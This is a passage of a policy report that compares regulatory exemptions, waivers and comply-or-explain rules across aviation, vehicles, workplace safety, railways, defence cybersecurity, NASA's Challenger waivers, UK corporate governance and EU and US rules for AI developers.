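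On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that the helicopter was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out because of security concerns, although it was only on a training flight. Under the exception, the Army did not have to show that flying without the broadcast that evening would be as safe, and nobody told the airline's crew that the helicopter was doing so.

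The investigators attributed the collision mainly to causes other than the exception. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) quotes the accident board's finding, which begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach. The board also found errors in the helicopter's altimeters and an excessive workload in the control tower, according to Flying's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision*. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management to the FAA and the Army.

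Flying lists among the contributing factors the jet's lack of ADS-B In, the companion system that shows pilots the aircraft around them and could have warned the crew earlier. No rule required the airline to have it. Without it, the crew could not have seen a broadcast from the helicopter on an ADS-B display, and the controllers already had the helicopter on radar. The exception removed one possible layer of protection, but another layer that depended on it was also missing.

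Congress has made more progress on the missing receivers than on the exception. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act and the House passed the ALERT Act, and negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two bills since the spring. On 17 November 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced a deal that would require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the military provisions were still under negotiation. Cruz expected a bill to pass before the end of the year.

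ADS-B In is most useful when the other aircraft is broadcasting. If the final bill keeps the military exception as broad as it was, civilian operators will pay for equipment that is least useful for avoiding the kind of aircraft that prompted the law.

### Vehicles without drivers

American car makers certify their own vehicles, so no official approves a new model before it goes on sale. A maker that can't meet a federal safety standard must apply to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for a temporary exemption under section 30113 of Title 49. The agency must invite public comment and find that the exemption is in the public interest, and the maker must establish one of four grounds.

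| Ground | What the maker must show about safety | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship | That it tried in good faith to comply | Makers of up to 10,000 vehicles a year; three years |
| The exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature | That the feature is at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 sales a year; two years |
| The exemption would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle | That it would not unreasonably lower the vehicle's safety | 2,500 sales a year; two years |
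| Compliance would keep an equally safe vehicle off the market | That the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption | 2,500 sales a year; two years |

Only two of these grounds require equal safety. The other two let a manufacturer sell a somewhat less safe vehicle, and much of the protection in those cases comes from the cap on how many can be sold. NHTSA can renew an exemption when it expires. Each exempted vehicle must also carry a permanent label identifying the standards it does not meet, which informs buyers but not pedestrians.

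Driverless vehicles fit this procedure awkwardly because Congress and NHTSA wrote the standards with a driver in mind. In February 2020 NHTSA granted its first exemption for a driverless vehicle, a small electric delivery vehicle made by Nuro that carries no people. Nuro could leave out the mirrors and the windscreen, and did not have to meet one of the rules on the reversing camera. NHTSA reasoned that these features would serve no safety purpose with nobody inside to use them. The exemption allowed up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, and NHTSA attached conditions, including reports on their performance.

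Equal safety was fairly easy to argue there. It is much harder to argue for a passenger vehicle, where the important question is whether the software drives as well as a person, which existing standards hardly address. In 2022, General Motors petitioned for an exemption for the Origin, a passenger vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, but it gave up on the vehicle and withdrew the petition in 2024 before regulators ruled on it.

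Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, at first certified that its vehicle without manual controls met the standards, and NHTSA investigated the claim. In August 2025 the agency closed the investigation and gave Zoox an exemption under a separate provision for research and demonstrations, which does not have the 2,500-vehicle cap. As a condition, Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles complied with the standards. Zoox's legal position therefore improved when it stopped claiming to comply and disclosed a deviation, even though the vehicle was the same.

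The cap frustrates companies that want to run large fleets. In 2017 the House of Representatives voted to raise it in stages to 100,000 vehicles, but the Senate never passed the bill. A low cap is a sensible precaution when the proof of equal safety is uncertain, because while the agency collects evidence from real roads, an error can hurt far fewer people than it could with 100,000 vehicles.

### "Alternative adequate means" under the EU AI Act

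The nearest AI counterpart is in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. The article requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice is presumed to comply, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer that follows neither the code nor an official European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission" (quoted in Kodama and Chen).

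This works more like the electronic lock than like Boeing's petition. The code is voluntary, so a developer that declines to follow it breaks no law and is claiming to meet the same legal duties by another method. The Act also has something closer to an exemption. Developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations must meet its safety requirements unless the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gives them a waiver.

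Article 55 does not specify what form the demonstration must take. The guidelines suggest the gap analysis already described, but the developer may have to do more. Because the AI Office will know less about how such a developer complies, it may ask more often for access to test the model, at any point in the model's life, and will typically want details of every modification. For a developer that updates its models often, this could be a bigger burden than signing.

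The Commission assesses the developer's case through the AI Office. Unlike the FAA, it does not have to give approval before release, so a developer can release its model and defend its methods afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access, and to have a model recalled. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so they may not have to make their case for those models until then.

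There seems to be no public record that any developer has submitted a case by this route since August, or that the Commission has decided one. Meta, which refused to sign the code, is the obvious candidate. xAI is not a candidate for these duties, because it signed the safety chapter. Developers may still have used the route, since Article 55 doesn't require them or the Commission to publish anything. Retired engineers and a pilots' union could read Boeing's petition and argue against it, but their counterparts in AI may never learn that a developer has made such a case or what it contained.

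### Equal to what?

A developer that took this route would lack a common standard to match. The aviation rules gave Boeing one, even if critics doubted that it had met it. The EU's code leaves each signatory to define how much risk is acceptable. The signatory has to set measurable risk tiers in advance, which at least stops it from changing its limit just before a release. But its estimates of risk may be purely qualitative, and nothing ensures that two signatories set the same limit. An outsider asked to match the code could reasonably pick the most tolerant signatory and claim to be as safe as that.

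A gap analysis avoids the problem by comparing measures rather than levels of risk. If the code calls for outside evaluators and the developer uses an internal team, the analysis can identify that difference, but it can't show whether using the internal team leaves the public any less safe.

The code also contains an equal-safety test. According to Kodama and Chen, a signatory need not bring in outside evaluators for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. Comparing two models is much easier than measuring the total risk of either. But the test has the same weakness as Boeing's comparison with the MAX 8 and 9, because matching an existing model is only reassuring if that model is safe. Small increases in risk can also accumulate if each new model becomes the reference for the next.

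Experience in use doesn't prove equal safety either. The disasters that most concern regulators are rare or have never happened, so a year without one proves about as little as Boeing's 6.5 million hours, and may well prove less. Flight hours are fairly uniform, and investigators can compare them with decades of accident records. Conversations with an AI model range from recipe requests to attempts to make a pathogen, and there is no agreed figure for how many of the dangerous ones end in harm.

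Some narrower claims can be tested. The invented company's filter would have stopped nineteen of every twenty dangerous requests. Suppose the company proposes a different safeguard, and independent testers fail to get any of 300 dangerous requests past it. By the same rule of thumb, the new safeguard's true failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the filter. On this evidence, a regulator could fairly call the new safeguard at least equal.

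People who want to misuse a model look for its weak points. One successful trick posted online can make the testers' 300 failed attempts irrelevant by the next morning, whereas publishing a way to overheat an engine inlet doesn't make the inlet overheat more often. An equal-safety finding for an AI safeguard would therefore need an expiry date and repeated testing, and the regulator would have to be able to withdraw it quickly.

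A cap like NHTSA's would also help, but less than it does for vehicles. The harm that exempted vehicles can do is roughly proportional to their number, so a cap of 2,500 limits it. If a safeguard against biological weapons fails, one customer may be enough to cause great harm, so the developer would need to limit who gets access as well as how many customers do.

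## Temporary exemptions tied to an implementation plan

When a regulator accepts an implementation plan in place of present compliance, it accepts that people will be less protected for a while. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption of this kind in its MAX 7 petition. Such an exemption can be reasonable if the loss of protection is small, something else makes up for it, and it ends on time. The deadline has been the hardest of these conditions to enforce in practice.

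### Temporary variances at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets safety standards for most American workplaces. An employer that can't meet a new standard by its effective date may apply for a temporary variance. According to OSHA's *Variance Program*, temporary variances apply only to newly published requirements, so an employer that has been violating an older one can't use them to delay compliance.

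The employer must first prove that it can't comply. OSHA's *Variances and other relief under section 6(b)(6)(A)* limits the acceptable reasons to being unable to get the necessary staff, materials or equipment, or to finish building work in time, so cost does not qualify. People with first-hand knowledge must support the claim.

The employer must also show that it is taking all available steps to protect its workers in the meantime, and that it has an effective programme for complying as quickly as practicable. Suppose a new standard requires a factory to enclose a machine that gives off a toxic vapour, and the supplier can't deliver the enclosure for eight months. The factory might issue respirators, shorten shifts near the machine and test the air every week until the enclosure arrives.

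Workers hear about the application while they can still affect it. The employer has to give a copy to their representative, post a summary where it normally puts notices, and tell them they can ask for a hearing. Workers bear the risk, and they may also know that the respirators don't fit or that a rival supplier has enclosures in stock.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 limits a temporary variance to one year or the time the employer needs to comply, whichever is shorter, and allows OSHA to renew it up to twice. An employer can therefore stay on a temporary variance for about three years at most.

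These conditions keep the extra risk small and brief and require the employer to tell the workers exposed to it, but they don't provide an equivalent level of safety. "All available steps" may be few, and a respirator that a tired worker has to put on properly is less reliable than an enclosure.

### Five more years for train control

American railways received far more extra time than a factory could, and people died because of the delay. Positive train control automatically brakes a train if the driver is about to pass a red signal or take a curve too fast. Congress required it in October 2008, a month after a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Railways had to submit implementation plans by April 2010 and have the system working by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most toxic chemicals.

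Most of the railways missed the deadline. OSHA would have accepted some of their reasons. Much of the technology was new, each railway's equipment had to work on other railways' tracks, and in 2013 the communications regulator held up thousands of radio masts for about a year while it considered their effect on tribal and historic sites. But the deadline could be met in some places. By the end of 2015, Amtrak, the national passenger railway, had the system running on most of the track it owned between Washington and Boston.

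In the autumn of 2015, railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on the affected lines rather than break the law. On 29 October, Congress moved the deadline to 31 December 2018. Each railway had to submit a revised plan within 90 days, with yearly targets for equipment, radio spectrum and training, and the Federal Railroad Administration could fine it for falling behind. A railway that had installed all its equipment by the end of 2018, and met several other conditions, could get up to two more years.

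Most railways needed those years as well. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it.

The clearest harm from the delay occurred on 18 December 2017. An Amtrak train making one of the first trips on a new route entered a 30 mph curve near DuPont, Washington, at 78 mph and derailed onto a motorway, killing three passengers. The NTSB found that a working train-control system would have prevented the accident, and under the original deadline the train could not lawfully have run without one. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the track owner's failure to protect the curve in some other way while the system was missing. An employer seeking a variance from OSHA would have had to address how it would protect workers in the meantime before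 getting any extra time.

Installing the system created hazards too. In February 2018 the freight railway CSX switched off the signals near Cayce, South Carolina, to upgrade them for train control. A crew left a switch in the wrong position, and an Amtrak train ran into a parked freight train, killing two Amtrak employees.

Congress may still have been right not to enforce the 2015 deadline. If the railways had carried out their threat, many passengers would have driven instead, and driving kills far more people per mile than rail travel does. By then Congress had few good options, because the 2008 law relied mostly on a single deadline seven years away, and a regulator can hardly shut down an industry when most of it is going to miss the deadline. The yearly targets in the revised plans gave the Federal Railroad Administration smaller requirements to enforce, which may partly explain why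 the second set of plans succeeded, although the technology had also matured.

### Plans without dates in defence contracting

American defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 security requirements, which cover matters such as passwords, encryption and access to buildings. A contractor that fell short had to write a plan for meeting the rest. For years, these plans did not have to contain milestones, and the security standard set no explicit time limit for completing them, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

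The department mostly relied on contractors' own statements. By October 2024 its assessors had examined 357 organisations, but the department expected 8,350 medium and large ones to need outside certification under the new programme.

An earlier audit had shown how unreliable those statements could be. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) sampled 26 contractors from a list of 12,075. Seventeen were unsuitable, mostly because they didn't hold the relevant information on their own networks. The auditors found deficiencies at all nine others, in areas including multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), strong passwords and the repair of known weaknesses.

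Nine contractors are too few to give a rate for the whole industry, and they were not a statistical sample. The auditors also found, more generally, that government contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors had the required controls, and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information. A contractor could therefore leave its plan unfinished for years without anyone in government noticing.

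The department announced the certification programme (CMMC) the same year to move away from self-attestation, but the programme did not enter contracts until 10 November 2025. The DoD Office of Inspector General still had two of the audit's recommendations open in 2025.

### What a contractor may still put off

CMMC keeps the plan of action but limits what can go into it and how long it can stay there. At Level 2, which applies to most contractors with sensitive information, a perfect score is 110. The assessor subtracts points for each unmet requirement, using the scale in eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*: five if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the information, three if the effect is specific and confined, and one if it is limited or indirect.

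CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements* reproduces the conditions for deferring a requirement. The contractor must score at least 80 per cent, or 88 points. It can defer only requirements worth one point, except that it can also defer the three-point encryption requirement if its encryption lacks only official validation. Six requirements can't be deferred whatever they are worth, including escorting visitors, logging who enters the building, and having a security plan for the system. Together, the lists in the two rules bar a contractor from ever deferring 63 of the 110 requirements.

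Four invented contractors show how the conditions work together:

| Contractor | What it has not done | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 deferrable one-point requirements; its encryption works but lacks official validation | 110 − 14 − 3 = 93 (84.5%) | Conditional status for 180 days |
| B | 23 deferrable one-point requirements | 110 − 23 = 87 (79.1%) | No status, because it scores below 88 |
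| C | Multifactor authentication for ordinary staff | 110 − 3 = 107 (97.3%) | No status, because this requirement can't wait |
| D | Escorts for visitors | 110 − 1 = 109 (99.1%) | No status, because this requirement can't wait |

Contractor A is eligible for a contract with fifteen gaps, while C is ineligible with one. This makes sense if the points correctly reflect how serious each gap is, because someone who steals an ordinary employee's password can get into C's network, and none of A's gaps should be as serious. If the department had required only a minimum score, it would have accepted C.

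Contractor A then has 180 days to close every gap and pass a second assessment of the deferred requirements. If it doesn't, its conditional status expires and the department can use its ordinary contractual remedies. The plan affects only whether the contractor may work before the deadline. Under the scoring rule, a plan "is not a substitute for a completed requirement", and the assessor deducts the points whether or not a plan exists.

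One way around the 180-day limit applies to controls that once worked but have since developed a fault. The contractor can record the fault as a "temporary deficiency" in a separate operational plan, and the assessor counts the requirement as met if the contractor reviews the fault and shows progress in correcting it. A typical case is a patch that invalidates an encryption product's certification. Some flexibility is unavoidable because no network stays free of faults for long, but the assessor has to decide whether a control has broken or never properly existed.

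### Certification without the outside assessor

The department had planned to have outside assessors check most of this work from 10 November 2026, when Phase II of CMMC would have required third-party assessments of contractors with sensitive information. On 13 July 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase II. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), it attributed the decision to prohibitive costs that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors must still meet the security requirements and assess themselves, and the government will carry out some assessments.

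Department officials also had to remove the suspended requirements from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October that a task force had since outlined short- and medium-term steps, but the suspension was still in force in mid-November.

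Suppliers had complained of long waits for audits as well as high costs, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. The head of one five-person company told a congressional hearing that it had been quoted just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that this figure covered preparation and repairs as well as the assessor's fee. Some of the money would therefore have paid for security that a contractor holding sensitive information was already required to have. The witness wanted the department to mark sensitive information more precisely, so that fewer companies would need the expensive protection, without lowering the standard itself.

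The suspension weakens the 180-day limit. A contractor that assessed itself at the start also carries out its own closeout assessment, so it decides whether its plan is finished even though it would lose contracts by reporting that it isn't. The Cyber AB, which accredits the outside assessors, told the department that contractors had tried self-assessment before and that it had failed. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in making that claim, but the 2019 audit supports the same conclusion.

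Many contractors have carried on despite the pause. In a survey by Redspin, a company that sells these assessments, 78.2 per cent said they were still working towards certification or already had it, and 21.9 per cent had delayed or slowed down. A large contractor can demand an outside assessment even when the government doesn't, and MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that only 10.6 per cent of subcontractors had heard from their main contractor that it was pausing its own requirements.

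The government can still punish a false assessment. In November 2026 two companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had billed for work while knowingly failing to meet security requirements. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists the alleged failures as missing security plans, corrective action plans not carried out, and inaccurate assessments. The government did not allege that anyone had broken into the companies' systems. The alleged failures began in January 2018, nearly nine years before the settlement. A penalty that late may deter other contractors, but it did not protect the information that was exposed in the meantime.

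### Six waivers before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each of these joints, and NASA had known since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, that gas could erode them.

In 1983 NASA waived its own requirement that a joint in the space shuttle's boosters have a dependable backup seal. In April 1985, gas burned through the first seal in a nozzle joint and damaged the second. That July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was resolved. He then waived it for every flight that followed. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident counted six consecutive waivers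 before Challenger's last flight, and found that the senior officials in charge of that launch had not known of the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers.

Each safe return made the next waiver easier to justify. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is no evidence about the next. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the same kind of calculation that applied to Boeing's engine inlets, that record shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of disaster was below about 12 per cent per flight. The earlier launches had also all taken place at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, while the temperature on the morning of the accident was 36°F (2°C), which made the rubber slower to seal.

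The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent nearly a decade on the case, wrote in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that she first took the waivers as evidence that managers were breaking safety rules, then found that the rules provided for them. Engineers would see a sign of danger, record it officially, study it, conclude that the risk was acceptable and let the shuttle fly. The damage they had accepted then became the baseline, and only something worse counted as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, the people involved were mostly conscientious and didn't see themselves as deviating.

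The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had attributed to culture what she should have attributed to power. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's executives overruled them. In his memoir, Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who refused to sign the launch recommendation, also described a decision made under pressure by people who had heard the warning. Vaughan answers this sort of criticism in her account of that night, where she argues that the engineers lost because they couldn't support their fears with the kind of data that everyone had learned to demand through NASA's reviews.

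Vaughan explains the years of waivers better than her critics do, but the critics better explain the evening before the launch, when people who recognised the danger lacked the authority to stop it. The two accounts lead to similar advice on designing temporary exemptions. Someone who is not responsible for the schedule should have to approve each renewal, and should judge it against the original requirement rather than the last flight. A limit on renewals, like OSHA's, helps even when everyone involved has stopped worrying. If NASA had allowed only two renewals of the first waiver, the fourth flight after July 1985 would have needed either a repaired joint or an open decision to abandon the constraint.

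### Waivers for government AI

US federal agencies use AI to help decide things such as who receives benefits and what medical care a patient needs. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, which required agencies to follow minimum practices when an AI system affected people's rights or safety. These included testing the system beforehand, assessing its likely effects and monitoring it in use. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system.

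An agency that could not meet the deadline could ask OMB for up to one more year for a particular system. It had to explain why it could not comply, what it was doing about the risks in the meantime, and how it would reach full compliance. These conditions closely resemble OSHA's, and an outside office made the decision. The main omission is a requirement to notify the people affected, who had no part in the application.

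In April 2025 OMB replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, which gave agencies another year to adopt a similar set of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. It also lets an agency waive a practice for a specific system if the agency's chief AI officer finds in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary of it with the reasons.

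The waiver is weaker than the earlier extension. Neither ground for granting it requires the agency to say when it will comply, and an impediment to operations can last indefinitely. The officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it, much as Mulloy was responsible for the boosters whose constraint he waived. OMB learns of the decision after the officer has made it.

People outside the agency therefore have to rely heavily on the published summary, and its usefulness depends on details that the agency may prefer to leave vague. Suppose an agency uses a model to flag benefit claims as possible fraud and waives testing before deployment. If the agency discloses only that testing would have delayed a critical programme, a rejected claimant learns almost nothing useful. If it named the model, the test it skipped, the human check that replaced the test and the date of the next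 review, the claimant's lawyer could ask whether the check took place. A bare count of waivers would be even less informative, since one waiver for a system that handles millions of claims could matter more than fifty for small systems.

### The EU code's first year

The European Union gave developers of general-purpose AI models extra time without asking for a plan. Their duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025. In questions and answers published with the code of practice in July 2025, the Commission said the AI Office would not treat signatories as having broken the code, or reproach them for violating the Act, if they did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing. The office would presume they were acting in good faith and work with them towards full compliance.

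The concession was smaller than it looks, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone. artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the first year as a grace period in which developers could work with the AI Office to meet the standards. The delay in enforcement also applied to companies that had not signed. Signatories gained an assurance about how the AI Office would regard their shortcomings. They didn't have to prove that they were unable to comply, put an interim safeguard in place or tell the public which commitments they had not yet met. In late 2025, the list of signatories therefore didn't show whether a company was following the whole code or only part of it.

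The Commission had reasons to be lenient. It published the code only about three weeks before the duties began, and some of its measures, such as access for outside evaluators, take months to arrange. It also wanted companies to sign. But an OSHA-style application would not have been a great burden for developers of this size, and it would have given the AI Office a list of gaps to check when the year ended.

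Since enforcement began in August 2026, fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The general presumption of good faith no longer applies, but the procedure in the code itself remains. At least once a year, a signatory must assess whether it has followed its own safety framework, explain any failure and describe what it has done to correct it. If it expects to fall short in future, it must also prepare a detailed plan for correcting the shortfall.

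This is closer to a real implementation plan, but unlike CMMC, the code has no list of safeguards that a developer may never postpone and no 180-day limit after which permission to operate expires. Under a rule like CMMC's, the hypothetical company that released its model without a biological-weapons filter could not have postponed the filter. It could still have deferred something with a limited effect, such as finishing internal records.

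For AI developers, the time limit would also have to apply to the missing safeguard and carry over from one model to the next. A defence contractor's network stays in place for years, so 180 days is a small part of its life, but an AI developer may replace a model within a few months. If each new model brought a new grace period, a developer could leave out the same filter indefinitely without missing a deadline. Someone other than the developer would have to set the limit, unlike in a plan that a company sets for itself, such as Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap.

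## Comply or explain, and deviation records in technical standards

A comply-or-explain rule lets a company deviate from a standard without permission if it publishes an explanation, whereas an employer that wants to delay complying with a workplace safety standard must first persuade OSHA. Comply-or-explain can protect people only if someone reads the explanation, can judge whether the reason is good, and can make the company change what it does.

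### Investors as judges

The "comply or explain" rule comes from British corporate governance. In 1992, after several corporate scandals, a committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code of good practice for the boards of listed companies. Companies had to disclose any departures from the code in their annual reports and give reasons for them. The committee wanted a single code that applied to all listed companies without forcing them all to adopt the same arrangements.

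The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a British regulator, now maintains the code's successor, the UK Corporate Governance Code. Companies must apply its broad principles but may depart from its more specific provisions. One provision limits chairs to nine years on the board, because a chair who has worked with the same executives for that long may stop challenging them. A company can keep its chair for a tenth year if it explains why. Marks & Spencer and British American Tobacco both extended their chairs' terms beyond nine years, and the FRC's chief executive has cited them as examples of the flexibility boards have, according to Board Agenda's *UK watchdog highlights governance code flexibility* (2026).

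The UK Listing Rules require companies to disclose a departure and give reasons, as Flockhart describes in *Corporate reporting FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*. A company that departs from a provision therefore breaks the rules only if it fails to disclose or explain the departure. But no regulation specifies what an explanation must contain. Shrives, who studied explanations from large listed companies, notes that this leaves shareholders and others to judge whether an explanation is adequate.

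Shareholders are in a fairly good position to do this. They lose money if the board fails, and they can question the directors, vote against them or sell their shares. People under the flight path of a home-built aircraft can do nothing comparable.

### What companies wrote

In practice, many explanations have given shareholders little to judge. Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, read the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to mid-2004. They checked each report against eight provisions, such as having separate people as chair and chief executive, for a total of 10,288 cases. Companies complied in 8,712 of these, or 84.7 per cent.

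The researchers sorted the other 1,576 cases by the explanation the company had given. In 17 per cent of these cases, the company gave no explanation, even though the code required one. The researchers called an explanation specific if it referred to circumstances of the company that a reader could verify, and general if it did not. GlaxoSmithKline gave a specific explanation when it said that employing executives on contracts with more than a year's notice helped to protect its intellectual property. Reuters gave a general one when it said that it considered a senior independent director "to be unnecessary at present".

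For most provisions, roughly two in ten departures had no explanation, six had a general one and two had a specific one. The share with a good explanation may be even lower, because the researchers did not judge whether the specific reasons made business sense. Companies rarely improved a poor explanation, and most repeated it every year until they complied.

The code may still have improved company boards. Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7 per cent to 91.4 per cent over the period, and the share of companies limiting executives' contracts to a year's notice rose from 35 to 80 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and the collapse of Enron in 2001 was also putting pressure on boards, so these rises can't all be attributed to the code. Sturm (2016), in *Corporate Governance in the EU and U.S.*, writes that companies tend to comply partly to avoid lengthy explanations.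 If that is right, the duty to explain works partly by making it inconvenient to depart from the code, and shareholders benefit because companies comply.

Explanations were no better elsewhere in Europe. According to GUBERNA's *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*, the consultancy RiskMetrics completed a study for the European Commission in 2009 that covered 270 listed companies in 18 member states and included surveys of investors and of directors' and business associations. In a 2011 consultation paper, the Commission reported that companies had failed to explain themselves adequately in over 60 per cent of departures. It responded with a non-binding recommendation on the quality of explanations, the option favoured in its *Impact Assessment* (2014).

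The FRC reviews the annual reports of a new sample of companies each year, 100 in recent reviews. The number disclosing at least one departure has varied a good deal:

| Year of review | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies disclosing a departure | 64 | 73 | 63 | 28 | 25 | 39 |

Most of the fall in 2024 came from one provision, that executives' pension contributions should match those of the wider workforce. More companies were complying with it because they had been able to move away from older contracts, according to the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024). In the latest review, companies most often departed from the provisions on the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and reviews of the board's performance. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reports that the FRC considers 39 departures broadly consistent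 with a long-term pattern of about a third. However, the FRC's own reviews from 2021 to 2023 found about two-thirds.

Companies now nearly always name the provision they have departed from, but the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) describes the quality of their reasons as inconsistent. In 2024 the FRC found that some companies gave no reason and others explained only one of their departures. It sorted 26 companies by what they had said about returning to compliance. Eleven had already complied during the year, three gave a date, three said they would comply but gave no date, and nine gave no indication.

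The FRC's latest guidance, *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), asks companies to set out the background, give a convincing rationale, describe the risks and what they are doing about them, say whether and when they will comply, and write clearly. It quotes a company that justified keeping a non-independent chair by saying the other directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". A shareholder can't check that, and directors who had stopped challenging the chair would probably say the same.

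A company can also explain a departure clearly without having a strong case for it. The code recommends an external review of the board's performance at least every three years. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) gives a model of a fuller explanation, from a company whose external review was due in 2021. The company had put the review off each year because of changes to the board, held internal reviews instead, and would decide in 2025 what to do next. Readers learn what happened and why, but after several years the company still hadn't committed to holding an external review.

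### How investors responded

Investors seem to have made little use of the explanations. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues compared companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations with companies that departed from the code and gave a general explanation or none. Shares in the first group returned about 5 percentage points more a year. When the researchers compared companies of similar size and market value relative to their accounts, the gap was more than 12 points.

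This doesn't show that better explanations raised share prices, because well-run companies may find it easier to explain themselves. The researchers also did not allow for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, though they thought it probably mattered. But if many investors had used the explanations to choose shares, they would have bought the first group and sold the second until most of the gap disappeared. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues concluded that the explanations contained useful information that share prices did not fully reflect.

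The supermarket company Morrison shows how late shareholders can act. It departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors, the outsiders who are supposed to question a company's managers. Shareholders apparently did not object while the business did well. In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more followed. Shareholders pressed for changes to the board only after this. Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. By July 2005 its shares had underperformed the main London index by nearly 40 per cent.

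A more recent complaint is that investors react too readily to the departure itself. The FRC (2026) says investors and their advisers have come to view departures with suspicion, so companies declare full compliance even when another arrangement would serve shareholders better. Companies have told the FRC that explaining a departure leads to votes against them at annual meetings. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because an investor can punish a departure without reading the reason for it.

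If investors do this, they treat a company with a good reason for departing much like one with a bad reason, and a company that hides its departure does better than either. The FRC has found several companies that claimed full compliance despite clearly departing from a provision. States have a similar reason not to file differences with ICAO.

### Waivers from codes of ethics

American law applies a similar rule to a code that each company writes for itself. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, its directors waived its code of ethics so that its chief financial officer could profit from deals with the company, according to FindLaw's *Corporate Ethics and Sarbanes-Oxley*. Congress responded in 2002 with section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which in effect requires public companies to publish a code of ethics and immediately disclose any waiver for their three most senior executives.

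In *Placebo Ethics*, Rodrigues and Stegemoller found only one disclosed waiver in five years across a random sample of 200 companies. To find what companies had left out, they compared these disclosures with information the same companies had to publish under an overlapping rule. They identified 33 cases in which a company appeared to have broken section 406. In another 70 cases, the company had stayed within the law by weakening its code so much that the code no longer prohibited the conflict of interest, so there was nothing to waive or disclose.

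Rodrigues and Stegemoller then looked at every waiver that companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, in the six years after the law passed. There were only 36, and share prices generally did not react to them. They think it more likely that companies filed notices only for harmless matters, and disclosed the awkward ones less openly or not at all, than that investors ignored the notices.

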